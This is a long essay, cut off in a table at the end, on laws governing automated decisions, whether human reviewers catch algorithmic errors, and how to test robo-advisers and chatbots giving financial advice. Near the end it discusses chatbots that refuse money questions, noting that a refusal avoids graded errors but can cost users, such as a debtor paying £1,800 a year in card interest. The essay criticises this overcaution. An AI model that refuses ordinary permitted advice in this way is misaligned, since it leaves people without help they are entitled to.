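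Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. In some cases companies first get 60 days to fix the violation (National Law Review, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). The attorney general must also write detailed rules by 1 January and scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October. Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit against the old law. That report may be out of date, or the suspension may apply only to the old law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still treated 1 January as the start date when he compared the Colorado and California rules in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

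Colorado's replacement law is easier for companies to follow, but it drops the duties that would have made them look for faults before anyone complained. However, it covers systems that other laws don't. Suppose an employer gives a software score 30% of the weight in a hiring decision, a work test 30% and an interview 40%. Local Law 144 does not apply, because the interview counts for more than the score. Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't either, provided that a manager really weighs all three. Colorado's law applies if the score is more than a trivial factor and affects who gets the job.

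### California and the robot boss

California has two sets of rules. The first, under its privacy law, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers larger businesses that use software to make significant decisions without human involvement. A business can avoid these rules by having a reviewer who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise it must explain in advance how the software works and either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for some hiring software that only assesses people's ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate.

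The second is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that it used the system. The worker can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

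Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The version he signed does not cover hiring or independent contractors, so it would not help an applicant with a complaint like Derek Mobley's against Workday, or a self-employed delivery driver.

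The duty to corroborate may also be weaker than it sounds. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law does not define "primarily". A reviewer may use the same data as the software, or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. Suppose the software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner was idle for three hours. A manager who checks only the scanner's log will confirm that it was idle, but he would have to ask her or her supervisor to learn that she was training a new colleague.

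### What the affected person gets

| Law | Notice that software is involved | Reasons | Human review or appeal | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Explanation on request | Yes, with the right to contest | No |
| UK 2025 Act | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes, with the right to contest | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Role of the system and main elements, on request | Oversight of the system, but no individual appeal | Usually no, the provider assesses itself |
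| US credit law | No | Specific main reasons | No, but she can dispute errors in her credit report | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | No | She can ask for another process, but the employer can usually refuse | Yes, yearly, for bias only |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | Within 30 days of a bad outcome | Yes, in certain circumstances | No |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Yes | On request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | No |
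| California SB 947, from July 2027 | After the decision | Description of her data, on request | The employer must corroborate, but she gets no appeal | No |

An explanation of the decision would have helped the woman with the false A$5,525 debt most. One line, "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight", would have shown her the mistake immediately. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer could question the rule, because the arithmetic was correct (A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000). The EU AI Act would probably not have applied, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. An agency can therefore do great harm with a simple calculation that the Act does not cover.

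As with refusals of care in Medicare Advantage, a right to appeal does not help people who never use it. An agency can learn much more from the appeals it receives by recording why each successful one succeeded. Ten successful appeals against the same calculation should be enough for the agency to suspend the calculation and reopen the earlier cases. Australia's financial regulator expected roughly the same of a firm with a faulty robo-adviser in 2016.

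## Do the people assigned to oversee a machine catch its errors?

Many laws on automated decisions, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, are based on the assumption that a person can correct the software. The FCA has warned, however, that a human in the loop does not automatically reduce risk. Whether review improves decisions depends on how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they overturn its correct answers.

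### How a second look can add errors

Suppose a robo-adviser makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 2% are unsuitable. An employee checks every recommendation before the customer sees it. She catches 40% of the unsuitable ones but also overturns 2% of the suitable ones.

| Recommendation | Number | She overturns | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Sound | 9,800 | 196 | 196 |
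| Total | 10,000 | 276 | 316 |

The error rate rises from 2% to about 3.2%. She handles 98% of the sound recommendations correctly, but they outnumber the unsuitable ones by 49 to 1, so she introduces more errors than she catches.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

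Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of its errors she corrects and f the share of sound recommendations she wrongly overturns, then ec must be greater than (1 − e)f, or c/f greater than (1 − e)/e. In this example c/f is 20 and would have to exceed 49, so the employee adds errors. She would reduce them if she wrongly overturned fewer than about 0.8% of sound recommendations, or if the system erred in more than about 4.8% of cases. If it erred in 20% of cases, she would cut the error rate to 13.6%. The same reviewer can therefore reduce errors when a system is inaccurate but increase them when it is accurate.

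The formula overstates her performance because it assumes that she always replaces an unsuitable recommendation with a suitable one. It also counts all errors equally. Her review is still worth having if missing an unsuitable recommendation does more than about two and a half times the harm of overturning a sound one. That is plausible when an unsuitable recommendation can cost a customer their house deposit and overturning a sound one leaves them with a slightly cautious portfolio.

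### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias makes people less likely to catch a machine's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that the bias produces: errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

The effect can be large even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The 40% catch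 rate in the robo-adviser example is therefore not especially pessimistic. However, the AI in the experiment was simulated, and radiologists may take more care over real patients.

Language models' mistakes are harder to catch because they are often well written. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite their training.

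People may also be unable to tell when the advice has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so reviewers' opinions of whether a tool was useful are weak evidence of whether it helped.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had little interest in the result. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own, though the radiologists are a reason not to rely on this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of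 a chatbot that helped patients move from primary to specialist care. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help could not be distinguished from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show that they would have caught its mistakes.

### Rejecting sound answers

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is sound. A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that reviewers can be prone to both.

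For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier either done timed sums, to represent job performance, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done more sums or repaid more.

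About a third of participants worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This made no difference to how often participants followed the advice.

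The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Following its ratings every time would have earned most of them significantly more money. Yet the generic AI influenced them enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Professionals working alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce the bias based on nationality.

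The professionals thus gave up some of the accuracy the AI offered, while their decisions still reflected some of its discrimination. This may be partly because the experiment paid them for performance and not for fairness, as many employers do. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

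False alarms give people another reason to ignore a machine, a problem often called alert fatigue. At the University of Michigan, where about one in eight sepsis alerts was correct, a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about seven times out of eight, but she would have missed every alert that could have helped a patient. The hospital has to reduce false alarms rather than tell her to be more vigilant, because checking every alert takes time away from other patients.

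Reviewers also need to stay good at the task itself, and working with AI may erode that skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, the share of errors that reviewers catch at launch will overstate the share they can catch two years later.

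### When people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

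The first result suggests that giving a bank's loan officers an AI adviser will probably improve their decisions. The second suggests that if the bank already has an accurate model, having loan officers check it may make its results worse. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually lowered performance compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination usually did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

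Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In the bird task, the AI alone got 27% of cases wrong and people working with it got only 10% wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. In the hotel task, people overturned more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. For example, a reader who can barely tell a fake review from a genuine one has little basis for overruling software that can.

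Newer trials with language models fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or used it for a second opinion. But doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. As models improve, more reviewers will be in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews.

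### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). His first objection is that the evidence does not support them. Some policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by software, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Others rely on human discretion, but people often use it badly. American judges, for example, regularly overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention.

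The strictest policies required "meaningful" oversight by reviewers who had the authority to overrule the software, understood it and considered all the relevant information. California's new privacy rules require much the same. Green replies that judges already have this authority, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists even when people are trained and told to check.

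Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useless if it must not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

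Oversight can also shift blame from the officials who choose a system to the staff who check its output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a poor investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but the chief had chosen to give them the system.

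Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show that the planned oversight works. The agency would first test this oversight on lay people, which is cheap, and then on the staff who would use the algorithm. It would publish its case, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Once the system was running, the agency would monitor how staff used it, including when they overrode it.

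People can sometimes catch software's errors, and Green's criticism should not be read as denying this. He cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Laboratory tests also have limits, because they cannot reproduce the conditions of an employee reviewing a 200th file at the end of the week. But Green is right that agencies should have to provide evidence that their oversight works. An agency that presents a reviewer as a safeguard is claiming that she catches errors, and it can test that claim. A bank or insurer could do the same without the public vote.

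### What a reviewer needs

An employee who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is much longer than the 1.2 seconds reported for Cigna's PxDx system, but not long enough to telephone a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A firm should therefore make it as quick to reject a recommendation as to approve it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

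More time helps a reviewer little unless she has information that the software lacks. The review *For the record* reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Drafts that bad leave a lot to correct, and a clinician who was present can compare a note with what the patient said. Even so, clinicians may overlook omissions. The robo-adviser's reviewer would do better if she could ask when the customer needs the money.

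It may help if reviewers decide before they see the software's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the ways to reduce over-reliance. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the proportion they were estimating was above or below 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38.

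Firms can also send reviewers only the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. A study of credit lending by the research institute HIIG found that human judgement matters particularly in ambiguous cases. Suppose the robo-adviser can identify 1,000 ambiguous cases that contain 120 of its 200 errors. If the same employee reviews only those, she catches 48 errors and introduces about 18. The total falls to 170, or 1.7%, and she reviews only a tenth of the cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a related idea on 72 physicians. ChatGPT's advice was deliberately wrong in half of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on evaluations from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other.

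Reviewers must be able to overrule the software without harming their careers. That was in doubt at naviHealth, where staff reportedly risked discipline for missing the software's target. Reviewers must also feel responsible for the result. According to an article on Mondaq, people who are remote from an AI system's decisions feel less ownership of them and are less likely to intervene when something seems wrong.

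None of this shows whether she catches errors, but a firm can measure that by planting some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. The robo-adviser's firm could mix 100 unsuitable recommendations into her ordinary work over several months and block any she approved from reaching customers. If she caught 40, her true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because absurd mistakes would inflate her catch rate. The firm should tell her that it plants errors, but not when.

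The firm should also record how often a reviewer overrides the software, but a higher rate can mean worse review. The employee in the first example overturned 276 recommendations, or about 2.8%, while a perfect reviewer would have overturned only the 200 bad ones, or 2%. A rate near zero is suspicious if planted errors are getting through, but a target for disagreement would only encourage staff to overturn sound recommendations.

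The firm therefore needs to know how many of her overrides were right. It can give a sample of them to an independent expert who sees both answers without knowing which came from the software. When there are only two possible answers, review reduces errors if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, only 80 of 276 (29%) were right. On that evidence, the firm should change the review or stop it. If it does not trust the software without review, it should fix the software.

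### Review for the sake of dignity

Some defenders of oversight think accuracy is too narrow a test. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A woman who is refused a loan may want to tell someone that she missed her payments because she was in hospital. She may feel more fairly treated if a person listens, even if the decision doesn't change.

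This is a good reason to let the applicant speak to someone who can change the decision. It does little to justify having an employee approve every file beforehand. The applicant never meets that employee and cannot explain anything to them, and an approval that takes a few seconds does little for her dignity.

Appeals are also more likely to improve accuracy. People who appeal often have a reason to think the decision was wrong, and they bring facts that the software did not have. If the system was wrong in 20% of appealed cases, even the employee who made the robo-adviser worse would reduce the error rate in those cases to 13.6%, without learning anything new from the applicants. But as Green objects, an appeal comes after the harm, so an organisation that offers appeals still has to look for errors itself.

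An organisation that decides a person should see every case, even if this produces more mistakes, should say how many more. For the robo-adviser, human review adds 116 wrong recommendations in every 10,000, and the customers who receive them may not think the review justifies the extra errors.

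## How can anyone tell whether automated advice was good?

A firm that tests its reviewer by planting bad recommendations has to know which recommendations are bad. Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, and banks learn which borrowers stopped paying. It is seldom as clear whether financial advice was good, and customers are in a poor position to judge.

### Why results and customers are poor judges

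Results depend partly on luck, so sound portfolios lose money in bad years and bad advice can pay off. For example, putting a house deposit in a share fund is a mistake even if the fund doubles.

Luck in investment returns takes too long to even out. Suppose one service's portfolios earn one percentage point a year less than another's on average, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of five points. Over n years, the standard error of the average gap is 5/√n points, so a one-point gap would take about 100 years to reach two standard errors. Adding customers hardly helps, because customers with the same portfolios are exposed to the same market movements.

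Customers' opinions are available sooner but are not much use. In a 2012 study, ASIC collected 64 pieces of retirement advice from people who had found their own advisers, a method called shadow shopping. It graded 39% of the advice poor, 58% adequate and 3% good. About 81% of the participants said they trusted their advice "a lot", according to InvestSMART, so at least half of those with poor advice must have trusted it a lot. InvestSMART's *The good, the bad, and the ugly* describes one of the better advisers, who left his client less confident by explaining that her money would not meet her needs in retirement, which might have lowered his ranking at a firm that judged advisers by customer satisfaction.

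Chatbots may widen this gap between how advice sounds and how good it is. The consumer group Which? (2026) told the FCA about research in which lay people preferred language models' legal advice to lawyers' because the models' advice was shorter and simpler, although research has consistently found significant errors in it. Paterson and colleagues point out that a robo-adviser's customer has nothing to compare her recommendation with, because it is meant only for her.

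### Four standards for one recommendation

People who call advice "good" may mean any of four things:

- Factual accuracy: the statements in it are true.
- Suitability: it fits the customer's circumstances, judged on what the adviser knew or should have asked at the time.
- Freedom from conflicts: nobody who shaped it gains from one answer over another.
- Outcome: the customer ends up better off.

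The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) describes a customer who owed about £9,000 on a credit card and was making only the minimum payments. The adviser knew this but recommended an investment fund. The regulator judged the advice unsuitable because the card's interest was likely to exceed the fund's returns.

Suppose the customer had £9,000 available and owed money on a credit card that charged 20% a year, and the bank earned a commission only if he invested. Everything the adviser said about the fund was true, and the fund then rose by 25%. A second adviser who was paid the same fee whatever she recommended would have told him to repay the card.

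| Standard | "Invest the £9,000" | "Repay the card" |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Pass | Pass |
| Suitability | Fail, because repaying saves a certain 20% | Pass |
| Freedom from conflicts | Fail, because of the commission | Pass |
| Outcome after a year | £2,250 gained, £1,800 paid in interest | £1,800 saved, £2,250 missed |

The bad advice leaves him £450 better off than the good advice. If the fund had fallen by 10% instead, the bad advice would have left him £2,700 worse off.

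Suitability is the fairest standard for a single recommendation, because it judges the advice only on what an adviser could have known. But a grader should also count outcomes that are certain from the first day. In a file from ASIC's *Financial advice* (2018), an adviser moved a 58-year-old from income protection insurance that cost A$132 a year to a new policy that cost A$7,552. Raising the old policy to the recommended level of cover would have cost a projected A$2,658, so it was clear when the advice was given that the customer would overpay by almost A$4,900 a year. The adviser also justified the insurance as protecting the customer's family from debt, although the customer had no debt and no family.

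Conflicts of interest are rarely visible in a single answer and are easier to detect in a pattern across many customers. In ASIC's 2012 study, commissions or fees based on the client's assets paid for 78% of the advice, yet much of that advice was adequate. At the ten advice firms in ASIC's 2018 report, the parent companies' own products made up 21% of the products on the approved lists but received 68% of the money. ASIC did not expect the two shares to match, but a gap that large is a good reason to read the client files. A tester could look for a similar pattern in a chatbot by asking it for a savings account a thousand times and counting how often it names each bank.

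### How regulators have checked human advisers

Automated advice should be judged against the quality of human advice, which regulators have tried to measure in three ways. In a file review, regulators read the adviser's records. In shadow shopping, real customers give the regulator the advice they received. In mystery shopping, recruits pose as customers.

The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), ran the best documented mystery shop in 2012. Its shoppers asked six banks and building societies how to invest £30,000 to £40,000, answered questions based on their real circumstances and secretly recorded the meetings. Assessors then checked whether each recommendation suited the customer's needs, tolerance for risk and timescale. Which? ran a similar exercise with researchers posing as retired savers. Professional Adviser's *High street banks panned after retirement advice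 sting* reports that only five of 37 bank advisers gave "good" advice.

Australia has the longest record of checking financial advice. *Shadow shopper* (Kelly, 2006) describes an early ASIC exercise on superannuation (workplace pensions). For a 2018 report, ASIC randomly selected files from the largest advice business of each of five big institutions. In every file, an adviser had recommended the institution's own pension product to a new customer. ASIC's *SMSF advice needs significant improvement* (2018) and *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (2025) describe two further reviews, which covered advice to set up a self-managed superannuation fund (SMSF), in which members run their own pension.

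| Advice | Sample | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superannuation, Australia, 2006 | 306 pieces of advice | Shadow shopping | 16% broke the law |
| Retirement, Australia, 2012 | 64 pieces of advice | Shadow shopping | 39% poor |
| Lump sums, Britain, 2012 | 231 meetings | Mystery shopping | 11% unsuitable, and 15% with too little information gathered |
| In-house pensions, Australia, January 2018 | 200 files | Random | 75% failed, including 10% likely to leave the customer significantly worse off |
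| Self-managed funds, Australia, 2018 | 250 files | Random | 91% failed |
| Self-managed funds, Australia, 2025 | 100 files | Chosen by signs of risk | 62% failed, including 27% with significant concerns about harm |

These rates don't show that Australian advisers were several times worse than British ones, because ASIC's file reviews failed advisers who had not shown that they met their legal duties, even if the customer came to no harm. The threshold for failure matters just as much. ASIC's 2012 rate would have been 97% instead of 39% if it had counted everything short of "good" as a failure, as Which? did for its headline figure. Advisers also failed to give customers correct information in 42% of the FSA's 231 meetings.

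The choice of customers can also change the measured rate of unsuitable advice. About a tenth of the FSA's shoppers said they needed their money back within three or four years, and most of them received unsuitable advice. They accounted for at least 12 of the roughly 25 unsuitable cases in the whole exercise. If half of the shoppers had needed their money back that soon, the rate would probably have been nearer 30% than the 11% the FSA found. The FSA also left out anyone with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, for whom the right advice might have been not to invest.

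The grade also depends on what the grader sees. One shopper told her adviser that she wanted to invest for three years and then take an exotic holiday. His written report said "at least five years". A grader who had only the file would probably have passed the advice, but the recording showed the discrepancy. A grader might also fail good advice because the adviser kept bad notes.

The last two rows are weak evidence of progress. Files in the 2025 sample failed less often, even though the sample was meant to contain riskier ones, but the two reviews selected different advisers in different ways. None of these exercises was a fair comparison of people with machines, which would give both the same customers and use graders who did not know whether a person or a machine had given the advice.

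### How far graders agree

The best evidence on whether reviewers agree comes from ASIC's *Financial advice* (2017). ASIC reviewed 160 customer files that the firms' own auditors had already checked. In 18% of the files, neither the auditors nor ASIC found a fault. In 57%, the auditors found some faults and ASIC found more. In the remaining 25%, only ASIC found faults.

ASIC and the auditors agreed on whether a file had any fault in 75% of cases. They would have agreed in about 54% by chance, given how often each found one. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore about 0.45, usually described as moderate. But in the 131 files where ASIC found faults, the auditors never found all of them, and they thought corrective action was necessary in 80, while ASIC thought so in 127.

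In every disagreement, the firms' auditors were more lenient. Their employers had an interest in a clean result, so independent experts might agree more closely. ASIC's 2018 review provides only limited evidence on this. ASIC staff graded 100 files and an outside company graded another 100 with the same template, and the results were "similar, but not identical". Because the two teams read different files, this shows only that they were about equally strict on average. They could still have disagreed about many individual customers.

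Checking advice before the customer sees it doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In the 2025 review, 47 files contained records of such a check, and ASIC was concerned about 33 of them, or 70%. It was concerned about 29 of the other 53, or 55%. Firms may have checked their riskier cases, which could explain the difference, but the checkers clearly let through many files that concerned ASIC.

Some people dispute the standard used to judge whether advice was good. MinterEllison's *ASIC reports on how large financial institutions manage conflicts of interest* records the view of the Financial Services Council, an industry body, that nobody should draw firm conclusions about advice before consulting the client and the adviser. Wootton (2018), in *ASIC report shows quality concerns still valid*, treated 130 of the 200 files as failures of record-keeping. ASIC's description of them was broader,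 covering customers who were probably a little worse off, customers who were unaffected, and files that contained too little to tell. The industry has a point, since advisers may have had good reasons that they never wrote down. But the law required them to keep records, and by the time anyone asks, advisers and clients know how the investment turned out, which may affect what they say.

When experts disagree about some of the answers on a test, the choice of answer key can reverse the ranking of the chatbots tested. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and competent advisers disagree about 15 of them. Chatbot A gets 78 of the other 85 right, and chatbot B gets 82. If the person who wrote the key happens to agree with A on all 15 disputed questions and with B on none, A wins by 93 to 82, even though it made more mistakes on the undisputed questions. The tester should report the 85 undisputed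 questions separately, where A scores 92% and B 96%. For the other 15, she could accept any answer within the range that experts defend.

### One investor, seven robo-advisers

That range can be wide. FINRA's 2016 report on digital advice includes a comparison of the portfolios that seven robo-advisers recommended for a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The proportion in shares ranged from 51% to 90%. If shares fell by 40% and other assets kept their value, an investor with £10,000 would lose £2,040 in the portfolio with the fewest shares and £3,600 in the one with the most.

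This comparison is ten years old, and the firms have probably changed their portfolios since. It also doesn't show which portfolio was right. A young saver with decades to wait can reasonably hold 90% in shares, but one who would panic and sell in a crash might be better off with 51%. An examiner can use the comparison to decide which firms to question, starting with those at the two ends of the range.

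Human advisers differ as well. Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that, among Canadian households, the adviser's identity explained more of the risk in a client's portfolio than the client's age, risk tolerance and other characteristics did.

Comparisons aimed at consumers are less helpful. Paterson and colleagues note that rankings of automated advice tools are often based on fees and ease of use rather than the quality of the advice, and that some include sponsored content. They found little academic research on whether these tools serve consumers well.

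### Tests of chatbots

In late 2025 Which? put 40 questions about personal finance, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Its experts graded each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’* lists the combined scores: Perplexity 71%, Google's AI Overview 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%.

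A tool could lose marks for being unclear or unhelpful, so a score of 71% does not mean it was wrong 29% of the time. If the questions were split equally among the five subjects, only about eight concerned money, far too few to rank the top four tools on financial advice.

The individual mistakes are more informative. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". The annual allowance for ISAs, British accounts in which savings grow free of tax, was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the rules. In the same test, an answer about tax refunds favoured paid services over the tax authority's free tools. Such an answer would be unsuitable for nearly everyone, even if every sentence in it were true.

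To give good advice, a chatbot would have had to correct the ISA figure and, before naming a fund, ask whether the user had debts and when she needed the money. Because the question contained a deliberate error, ChatGPT's failure does not show how often ordinary users get bad answers.

Academic tests have been more favorable to automated advice, at least in part. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf, Meiler and Streich (2025) asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in risk tolerance, country, experience and other respects. The models generally adjusted the portfolios sensibly to the investor. The portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones, and there was no evidence that the models treated women differently from men.

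*Biased Echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) reports four studies in which language models' portfolios added risk in five ways, including concentration in particular countries and industries, a focus on recent trends, and funds with higher costs. Telling the models to avoid these biases helped only partly.

The two papers apply different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. Fieberg and colleagues rely partly on past returns, and a model trained on text from those years may favour investments that the text reported as doing well. A portfolio full of recent winners will then score very well in a test on past returns but may still be badly diversified. High costs reduce returns whatever the market does, and the second study is the stronger guide on costs. Neither study compared the models with the ordinary high street advisers whom the FSA tested.

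All of these results come from older models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of any of the three tests on the newest ones. Newer models may well give the correct ISA allowance, particularly if they look it up. It would be a mistake to treat the 2025 scores as a measure of today's chatbots, but the same questions are worth asking again.

### What a single question misses

Real customers leave things out, so a tester who types one complete question has already done much of an adviser's work by deciding which facts matter. The FSA's shoppers had no script and answered whatever the adviser asked, so an adviser learned about their debts only by asking. A chatbot could be tested the same way. The tester would pose as a man who owes £9,000 on a credit card, ask where to invest, and mention the card only if the chatbot asked about debts. The chatbot would fail if it recommended a fund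 without asking, however well it described the fund.

In a long conversation, an adviser can also overlook what the customer said earlier. One of the FSA's customers said that she wanted "safety" and did not want to risk her money. The bank's questionnaire then rated her risk tolerance as medium, and the adviser recommended a medium-risk portfolio without raising the contradiction. A chatbot could make the same mistake if a user mentions a house deposit, spends twenty messages on other subjects and then asks for a fund recommendation. The tester should also have the customer push back, because an adviser should not give way to a client's bad idea.

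Asking once also misses the variation in generative AI's answers. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten, a chatbot correctly tells the man to repay his card. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing no error, but if she asks ten times, the chance falls to 35%. Average scores can also hide serious errors, because a chatbot that is slightly wrong for everyone can get the same score as one that is disastrously wrong for a few people.

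These tests grade only the advice a chatbot gives, so they miss the harm from advice it withholds. A chatbot that refused every question about money would make no errors in any of them. But if the man with the card would have paid it off after good advice, refusing costs him £1,800 a year, more than many bad recommendations would. Few British consumers use traditional advice, and Mills puts the amount sitting in low-interest accounts at £300 billion. Which? itself accepts that AI could help people search for better products and overcome inertia.

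Testers should therefore count how often a chatbot refuses to answer, and researchers should study what people do with the answers they get. They could, for example, give a chatbot to one group of savers and not to a similar group. After a year, they could compare outcomes that luck barely affects, such as interest paid on credit cards, fund charges and the rates on savings accounts.

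## How many answers must be checked, and can software do the checking?

A financial expert might need 20 minutes to grade one answer from an advice service. If the service gave two million answers a year, grading them all would take about 667,000 hours, or nearly 400 people working full time. A firm with that many answers has to check a sample, use software to do some of the grading, or both.

### What a clean sample proves

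Suppose experts check 300 random answers and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all answers were bad, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the firm can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. But at two million answers a year, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 20,000 bad answers.

For a clean sample of n answers, the highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

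| Clean random checks | Failure rate still possible | Bad answers a year | Hours of checking |
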